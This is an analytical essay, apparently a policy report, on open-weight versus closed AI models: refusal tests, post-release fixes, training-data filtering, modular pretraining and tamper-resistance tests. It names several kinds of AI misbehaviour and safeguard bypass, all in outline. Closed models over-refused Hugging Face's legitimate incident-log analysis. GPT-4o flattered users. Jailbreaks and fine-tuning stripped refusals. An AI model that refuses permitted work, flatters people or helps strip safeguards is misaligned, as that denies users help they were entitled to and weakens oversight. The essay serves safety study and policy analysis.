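Nobody had removed the refusals from the GLM and Kimi models used in these tests. The failures therefore reflect how Z.ai and Moonshot trained and ran their models, and provide little evidence about the effects of publishing weights. Grok 4.5, whose weights are closed, also did badly in FAR.AI's tests. Even when a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse firmly, other people can produce versions that don't, as happened with gpt-oss.

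Better training can fix weak refusal, at least for people who use the original model. This would help a school that builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model and doesn't want it to explain bomb-making, or a host that serves the unmodified model to thousands of customers. Such training would do much less against someone willing to download an altered copy.

A good score on a refusal test can therefore mean less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Most users of a closed model that refuses 99% of harmful requests will encounter those refusals, but users of an open-weight model with the same score can remove them. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because its tests covered only misuse through prompts.

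### When refusal blocks a defender

Central restriction also hinders people with good reasons to ask about dangerous things. The clearest case is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI (2026) has linked to an evaluation of its own models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the closed models its staff tried first blocked requests to analyze the log because it contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it,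 inside the company.

GLM-5.2 is the same model that never refused CAISI's exploit tasks. That looked like a failure in the assessment, but Hugging Face needed a model that would work with attack code. A developer that trains a model to avoid exploit code altogether will hinder both attackers and the people who investigate them. To help only the investigators, the developer needs information about the user that isn't in the request.

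An access tier can provide that information, and Hugging Face, a well-known company, could easily have proved who it was. But it discovered the problem in the middle of an incident, when it had little time to apply for access. Even with an access tier, a company has to send sensitive data to the provider, which it may not want to do straight after a break-in. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for attacks by having a capable model they can run themselves, but adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

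Safety researchers have the same difficulty. To test the safeguards of closed models, FAR.AI prepared harmful requests using open-weight models whose refusals were weak or had been bypassed. It used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek V4-Pro to write many of the requests, and open-weight models to rate them because closed models frequently refused.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. He argued from this that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. If anyone can already download a model that does a task well, refusing the same task on a closed service gives little protection and mostly inconveniences legitimate customers.

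The argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the best closed models can do. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on building exploits for 41 known flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models, tested with their filters switched off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Restricting those models could keep this ability from attackers for a few months, until open-weight models catch up. A developer that accepts both points would relax its limits on routine bug fixing and keep them on the most advanced exploit work, although the two can be hard to separate.

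### Whether wide access helps defenders more

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. More than 70 companies made this argument in an industry letter in July 2026. Attackers ignore usage terms and can use stolen accounts, jailbreaks or altered models, while a defender who follows the rules may get a refusal, as Hugging Face did. On this view, publishing the weights gives defenders an ability that at least some attackers would have had anyway.

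Open weights also let outsiders look for flaws in the model. In *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Cybernews reports that Mazin Gilbert, director of the Agentic AI Foundation, accepts that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities but argues that this also makes it possible to fix them. Attackers can use what they see too, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

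Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post on the company's website. In it, Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei agrees that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccine development.

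Cybersecurity and biology differ in what defenders must do after the model has answered. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, it may also be able to write the repair, and the browser's maker can send an update to millions of computers at almost no cost per copy. Many organisations install updates late, so attackers still have an opportunity, but a better model speeds up much of the defender's work. If a model helps design a vaccine, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to the public. An attacker needs to make a virus only once because it then spreads by itself.

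Amodei uses the example to warn about future models, and he offers no measurement of how much current ones help. An attacker would also need laboratory skills that a model may be unable to supply. Amodei's company sells closed models and would gain if customers distrusted open ones, although he supports mandatory safety testing for both kinds. Restrictions hinder legitimate work in biology too, because vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that a weapons maker would.

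Even so, his argument is a good reason to treat the two fields differently. In cyber security, a model that refuses exploit work can leave a defender helpless during an attack, as the Hugging Face case shows. In biology, a more permissive model would speed up defence only slightly. The case for withholding the most dangerous abilities is therefore stronger in biology, whether the developer does so through access tiers on a closed service or by not publishing the weights.

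## Correcting or withdrawing a model after release

Developers discover some flaws only after people start using a model. The provider of a closed model can then change or withdraw it for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but each person who has a copy of the old one decides whether to switch.

### How a closed provider fixes a flaw

The provider first has to learn of the flaw, whether from its own monitoring, users' complaints or outside testers. The quickest remedies work without changing the weights. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions its software sends to the model with each conversation, or add a filter that blocks the requests causing trouble. Retraining the model takes longer and may introduce new faults. If an earlier version worked well, the provider can return to it. In either case, the provider redirects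 requests to the corrected model, and customers get it without having to do anything.

OpenAI used two of these remedies in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

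The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Although OpenAI had full control of the servers, some users had the flawed model for several days.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

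The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did much less harm because OpenAI could return to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way. If OpenAI had published the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could have replaced the model in ChatGPT but not in other people's products.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

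Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. The Tribune's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the Department of Commerce had imposed export controls on the model. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

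The order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a broader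 worry in Washington that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was too minor to justify a withdrawal. It had set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it believed the Amazon technique unlocked only some of these harmless tasks. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also warned that if governments withdrew models over such findings, almost nobody could release a new one, because no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak.

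Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. If the comparisons are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But the model had been public for only three days when the order came, and officials may not have known whether the technique could unlock anything worse. Suspending a closed model gives people time to find out, and the service can be restored afterwards, but nobody can suspend the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

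Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to The Straits Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

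It is hard to know which of these changes persuaded the government. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

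Anthropic has since used the same central control to loosen restrictions. In August it changed Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the next version's cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests.

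The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can agree on when to act. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much more they let someone do than existing tools would, and for how many different tasks. It also rates them by how much work an attacker needs to put in and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An open-weight developer could use such a scale to decide how urgently to warn people.

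### Correcting an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can retrain it, publish the new weights and explain what was wrong with the old ones. It can also ask hubs to take down the old files and hosts to stop serving them. A host that agrees can move all its customers to the new version at once, as a closed provider would. People with private copies have to hear about the problem, then download, test and install the new version themselves. If they fine-tuned the old version, they may have to fine-tune the new one too.

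Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove the copies that people have already made. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and then put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers apologised on Hugging Face and promised to release the model again after finishing the test. They had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so the people who re-uploaded them were probably within their rights.

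When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 8x22B, at least one company, OctoAI, was already running it for customers. OctoAI published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. An outside company could therefore run the kind of check that the developer had missed, but it could also keep serving a model that the developer wanted offline.

Google faced a similar problem with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its service for developers. In a follow-up letter in November, Blackburn objected that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications, and told Google to shut its models down until it could control them (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company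 Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google could shut down Gemini, its closed model, but not other people's copies of Gemma.

Removing Gemma from AI Studio still stopped people from getting its false claims there. Google could also publish a more accurate version, which would help developers who adopted it but leave the others with the old errors. Blackburn pointed out that Gemini did not invent an allegation when given the same question, so Google may already have known how to reduce the problem.

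### How much use remains exposed

The effect of a correction depends on where people run the model and how many of them install the fix. The share of use that is still exposed to a flaw can be written as:

E = D(1 − d) + H(1 − h) + P(1 − p)

D, H and P are the shares of use on the developer's service, on other hosts and on private copies, and they add up to 1. Each lowercase letter is the fraction of the corresponding share that has received the fix.

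Take an invented model with 30% of its use on the developer's service, 40% on other hosts and 30% on private copies. The developer and all the hosts install a fix within a week. After a month, half of the private use has moved to the new version. The exposed share is then:

E = 0.3(1 − 1) + 0.4(1 − 1) + 0.3(1 − 0.5) = 0.15

So 15% of use still has the flaw after a month. If a closed model's weights have not leaked and we count cloud partners as part of the developer's service, H and P are zero, and the exposed share falls to zero once the provider has switched all users.

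In this example, if hosts responsible for a quarter of the hosted use ignored the warning, they would raise the exposed share from 15% to 25%. A developer that wants its fixes to spread should therefore know which hosts serve its model and have a way to reach them quickly.

The formula is less useful for deliberate misuse, because it counts all use equally. Suppose 1% of all use is criminal and takes place on private copies. If everyone else installs a fix that makes the model refuse criminal requests, the exposed share falls to 1%, but that 1% contains all the criminal use, so the fix has prevented none of it. A criminal who had been using a host could also switch to a private copy of the old version once the host installed the fix.

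### The comparison with software updates

Developers of open-source software also have to correct copies they don't control. For example, on 18 May 2026 the Drupal project, which makes free software for running websites, announced that it would publish an important security fix two days later, between 17:00 and 21:00 UTC (Drupal, 2026). It urged site owners to keep that time free because attackers might work out how to exploit the flaw within hours or days. Its security team kept the details secret until the fix was ready.

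The team also helped people who had neglected earlier updates. It prepared fixed releases for some versions it no longer supported. For the much older Drupal 8 and 9, it supplied patch files that owners had to install by hand and that came with no guarantee. Attackers began exploiting the flaw after the fix came out, according to heise online's *Patch now! Attackers exploiting critical malicious code vulnerability in Drupal*, although the extent of the attacks was unclear.

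Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, compares Drupal with open-weight AI in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that the Drupal project isn't responsible when someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website, but that it controls how it handles a reported vulnerability.

The comparison with software updates works well for accidental flaws in models that honest people use. If a hospital's model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug, the hospital wants to know about it and get a better version. The developer can help by accepting private reports, announcing when a fix will come and supporting customers who still use an old version, much as Drupal does.

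Even then, a model can be harder to update than a website, because retraining can alter its answers on subjects unrelated to the flaw. The hospital would have to test the new version on all its important tasks before using it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia warn in joint guidance that retraining and redistributing weights may be too slow to keep up with new threats. They advise companies that run open-weight models to keep filters and other controls that they can update quickly.

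The comparison with software updates fails for misuse because the person who would have to install the fix is the person it is meant to stop. A Drupal site owner can install an update to shut an attacker out. But if a criminal uses an open-weight model to write malware, the criminal controls the copy, and the victim can't update it. The criminal might even learn from a public warning which version to keep.

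People have organised to keep models that a site wanted to remove. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban image models made to recreate real people's likenesses, after pressure from payment processors. Some people had used such models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai's users downloaded the models before the site removed them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face could remove them too, but the same people could archive them again.

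### Whether outside reviewers make up the difference

Supporters of open weights reply that a model with more reviewers will have fewer flaws in the first place. This argument appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter published in July and signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. The signatories accept that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that many teams can examine and repair an open model, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

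Outside teams have repaired faults in open-weight models from large companies. In January 2025, Unsloth (2025), which makes tools for fine-tuning, reported four bugs in Microsoft's Phi-4. One was an incorrect marker for the end of an answer, and another could make a fine-tuned model keep writing forever. Unsloth published corrected copies. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the programmer Simon Willison credits the team with finding the cause of strange text he had noticed at the end of Phi-4's answers.

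In August 2025, Unsloth found errors in the template that formats conversations for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and corrected it in its own uploads. Another developer built on that work in *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which fixes more crashes and adds checks against prompts disguised as the model's own instructions, though anyone running the template can turn those checks off.

These examples show that outsiders can find and fix faults without waiting for the developer. But the faults were in the settings and templates that come with the weights, and fixing them mainly made the models more reliable. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would mean changing the weights themselves, so these examples are weak evidence that volunteers could do it. Anyone who had already downloaded Phi-4 got the corrections only if they heard about them and replaced their files.

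Outside researchers also review closed models. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass without access to the weights, and Anthropic has set up a programme for other researchers to report such techniques. Such researchers can't examine the model's internal workings, or publish a corrected copy if the provider ignores their report. But when the provider does act, every customer gets the correction.

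More reviewers can therefore shorten the time before a fix exists and reduce the number of flaws in later versions, but they can't make people install the fix. In the invented example, even if outside reviewers found the flaw and published a fix on the first day, half of private use could still be on the old version a month later.

### When users don't want the change

A provider's power to correct every copy of a model also lets it make them all worse. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o without announcing it, because it expected users to notice little difference. Users could not refuse the update. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes, but that promise does not let users refuse them.

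Fable 5's customers had even less say. The hundreds of millions of people with access to the model all lost it on a Friday evening because of a technique that few of them would have used. When the model returned, programmers got more false alarms on ordinary work. A company that depended on Fable 5 could ask Anthropic for an exception, but it could not keep running the version it had tested.

Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can compare a new version with the old one and keep the old one if they prefer it. This matters to a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment with exactly the same model, or to a business that has spent months adapting one. The industry letter's warning against being locked into a single provider partly refers to this. Closed providers can offer something similar by keeping old versions available, but they decide for how long.

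Users of an open model are free to keep a version even after its developer warns of a flaw. A hospital may have good reasons to stay with a model its doctors know well, and the warning may concern a task the hospital never uses it for. But the hospital has to make that judgement itself, and if it gets it wrong, the developer can't switch the model off.

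## Safeguards that must be built in before weights are published

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their safety work before publication, because they can't monitor, filter or correct private copies afterwards. An open-weight filter, such as the Shieldstral classifier that the French company Mistral AI introduced in August 2026, helps only if the person running the model chooses to use it.

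The developer must also plan for people who will alter the model. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering require more of both. Refusal training does little to help, because the hazardous knowledge remains in the weights. Keeping that knowledge out of the model, or making it hard to recover, works better. The developer can also test its safeguards by attacking its own model before publication, and widen access in stages.

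### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. If that text contains nothing about a hazardous subject, an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than just get it to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives.

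The filter had two stages. First, a program checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen", which another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then screened the rest for documents to discard. Because it screened so few documents, the classifier used only about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

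The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, including one model trained on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore accepted almost half of what the list had flagged, which suggests that the strict filter discarded much harmless science.

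To measure the models' knowledge, the team used public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version that never showed the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability.

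The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

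A University of Oxford (2025) press release quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper supports a weaker claim. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. The 305 million tokens used in the attack were less than 0.06% of the amount used to train the model. A government laboratory could afford far more processor time and training text, though the text would have to be suitable, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

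The models were also small and less capable than others of their size, and the team had not trained them as assistants. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might recover more than theirs did. They published the models, so other researchers can try those attacks.

### When the missing text is in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from the weights, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An attacker who finds the right paper can therefore get around the filter without changing any weights.

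Another method, circuit breaking, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt defeated every defence the team tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

How much web access weakens filtering depends on what the model adds to the papers it finds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model gives limited help, because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. However, a novice might find a paper but not understand it, or not know which of 50 papers matters. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject may also search for information about it less well than an expert model, just as human novices search less well than experts, but they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would still reduce the help a novice gets from a model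 with web access.

The same weakness makes filtering less of a burden for legitimate users. A scientist developing a gene therapy may need to know how well different viruses carry genes into cells, which is one of the subjects in the team's test. She can give a filtered model the papers it lacks. The provider of a closed model could also connect it to a database of sensitive papers for vetted customers only.

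### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering training data works best when the hazardous ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small part of the data. Much of the knowledge needed to work with a dangerous virus is like this, so a developer can remove specialised virology papers without removing the text from which the model learns to write English or do arithmetic.

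Filtering training data seems to work less well against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model can produce insults without any rare knowledge, so removing some insults from its training data may make little difference.

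Hacking depends heavily on skills that a model also uses for ordinary programming. The model must understand code to find a flaw in a program, and it must write code, run it and correct its mistakes to exploit the flaw. Bengio and colleagues note that the coding skills that make a model commercially valuable can also help with cyberattacks. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but removing all the code would ruin the product.

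OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss support this view. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the model's failures on hacking tasks came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Developers are working hard to fix these problems for ordinary customers, and each fix could also make the model better at hacking.

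Even in biology, the result depends on how thoroughly the developer filters. OpenAI used a filter for hazardous material on gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cuts for its closed model o4-mini, but the two models did about equally well on general and biology tests, so halving the datasets had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because if 1,000 documents explain a technique, a model can probably still learn it from 500.

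### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data removes knowledge from the model for every user. To offer vetted laboratories a version that can discuss advanced virology and everyone else a version that can't, a developer has to train two models. Anthropic considers this too expensive for the largest models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper way to get several versions. The team, mostly from the company AE Studio with some members from Anthropic, calls its method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds several small modules to the model's layers, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core that is always active. The output of a layer is:

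output = core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each A is a module for one subject. Each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if the developer has removed it.

When the model trains on general text, the core learns. When it trains on virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the core learned from about half of the batches in the main experiment. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and removing the module removes that knowledge.

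Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights, using modules for four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. The team got five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. They could also switch on any combination of the four modules, which allows 16 versions.

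GRAM worked better than filtering when many documents had no labels. The team measured how well each model predicted text on a removed subject, and expressed the result as the share of ordinary training that would produce the same performance. The figure was 85% for filtering and 60% for GRAM when half of the data was labelled. A figure of 60% doesn't mean the model knew 60% of virology, because a model can predict many words in a virology paper just by knowing English. The difference between the methods matters more, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Roland and colleagues think once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

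For an open release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest, and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. A developer that wants only one public version would gain less from this, because filtering the training data already produces such a version in a single training run, if the developer can identify the hazardous documents.

The evidence that GRAM withstands tampering is thinner than the evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted attempts to restore a removed subject about as well as filtering did, but each attempt used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of whether the models could help with a real attack. The cybersecurity module learned from research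 papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code, so removing the module could leave much of the model's hacking ability in place.

The separation between removed and retained subjects became clearer as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the team ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and doesn't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models when they published it.

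### Training a model to resist tampering

If a model has already learned something hazardous, the developer can try to remove it by further training, which researchers call unlearning. It is difficult to do this without damaging the model's other knowledge. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model to keep its internal activity the same on harmless text, but pushes that activity in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer process the hazardous subject properly.

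Tamper-resistant training adds a simulated attacker. The developer looks for weights, w, that make this sum as small as possible:

R(w) + λH(T(w))

R is the model's error on ordinary tasks, T(w) represents the weights after a simulated attack, and H measures the harmful ability the attack has recovered. The developer chooses λ to set how much resistance to attack counts relative to usefulness. In each round, the software attacks the model, measures the harmful ability recovered, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less successful.

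The method can train a model only against attacks its designers simulate, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods train against a narrow class of attacks, and that a model may resist some forms of tampering but not others. Simulating more varied attacks might help, but would make training more expensive.

Defences have often performed better in their developers' tests than in other researchers' tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap comes from the difference in units, because each step usually uses several examples. With 16 examples per step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.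 But the units don't explain the whole gap, since Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can reverse some unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the team that built the models. We have more reason to expect filtering to last, because it keeps the model from learning the material, but the figure would be more convincing if it held up against attacks by outside researchers.

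Stronger resistance can also damage the model, and a developer has little reason to publish a model that customers don't want to use. Casper and colleagues find that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce general knowledge and fluency considerably. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison, partly because earlier studies had found these side effects and partly because it was expensive and difficult to run.

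A different approach is to teach the model false information about a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with two sets of altered biology papers, one with errors only an expert would notice and one with obvious changes. Neither improved much on filtering, and training on them often raised the models' scores on tests of hazardous biology. The team suspects that even false papers made the models more familiar with biology and therefore better at guessing. The researchers also changed each paper separately, so the false claims may not have formed a consistent account that the model could learn.

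### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can test how well its safeguards resist tampering by attacking its own model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before publishing them in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

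Initial fine-tuning to stop the model from refusing reduced its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. The decision to release the model therefore had to depend on what it could do once its refusals were gone.

The team then trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

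| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
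| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

Fine-tuning helped more in biology, mainly because the model stopped refusing and browsed the web. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the original model had not refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could add little. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might make that many attempts, but doing so against a live network would risk attracting attention.

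After testing a modified version of the model, OpenAI concluded that publishing the model might add slightly to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. The results contributed to its decision to release it. The test was much more informative than a refusal score for the unmodified model.

### How far to trust the result

One weakness Wallace and colleagues acknowledge is that they didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, because they lacked the capacity to do so for each one. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But it leaves open how dangerous the other models could become if the same attacker fine-tuned them.

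Other weaknesses in the testing could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The team used fairly small specialised training sets and simple software tools, and it didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. A well-funded attacker might do better on all three. Most of the tests measured harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, so they only indirectly estimate how much the model would help a real attacker.

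A model with published weights can carry more risk than o3 even if both get the same score, because OpenAI could still restrict or withdraw o3 if its judgement turned out to be wrong. A developer may therefore need a larger margin for error before it publishes weights.

The margin may also shrink after release. Someone can connect an old open-weight model to better search tools, or fine-tune it with a method that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than existing models, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models.

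OpenAI chose the tests and the risk threshold, and it wanted to release the model. SecureBio provided some outside evidence on biology, but its involvement ended before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were available. A test would be more convincing if outsiders chose the attacks and had a comparable budget, although few could afford it.

### Which open developers report tampering tests

Casper and colleagues looked for reports of such work in the documentation of ten open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. They chose the most downloaded model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face.

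Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. Alibaba and Google gave this only a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it a dedicated section for Granite 3.3. Some of the six described later safety training rather than removing hazardous text before pretraining, so fewer than six may have used anything like the *Deep Ignorance* method.

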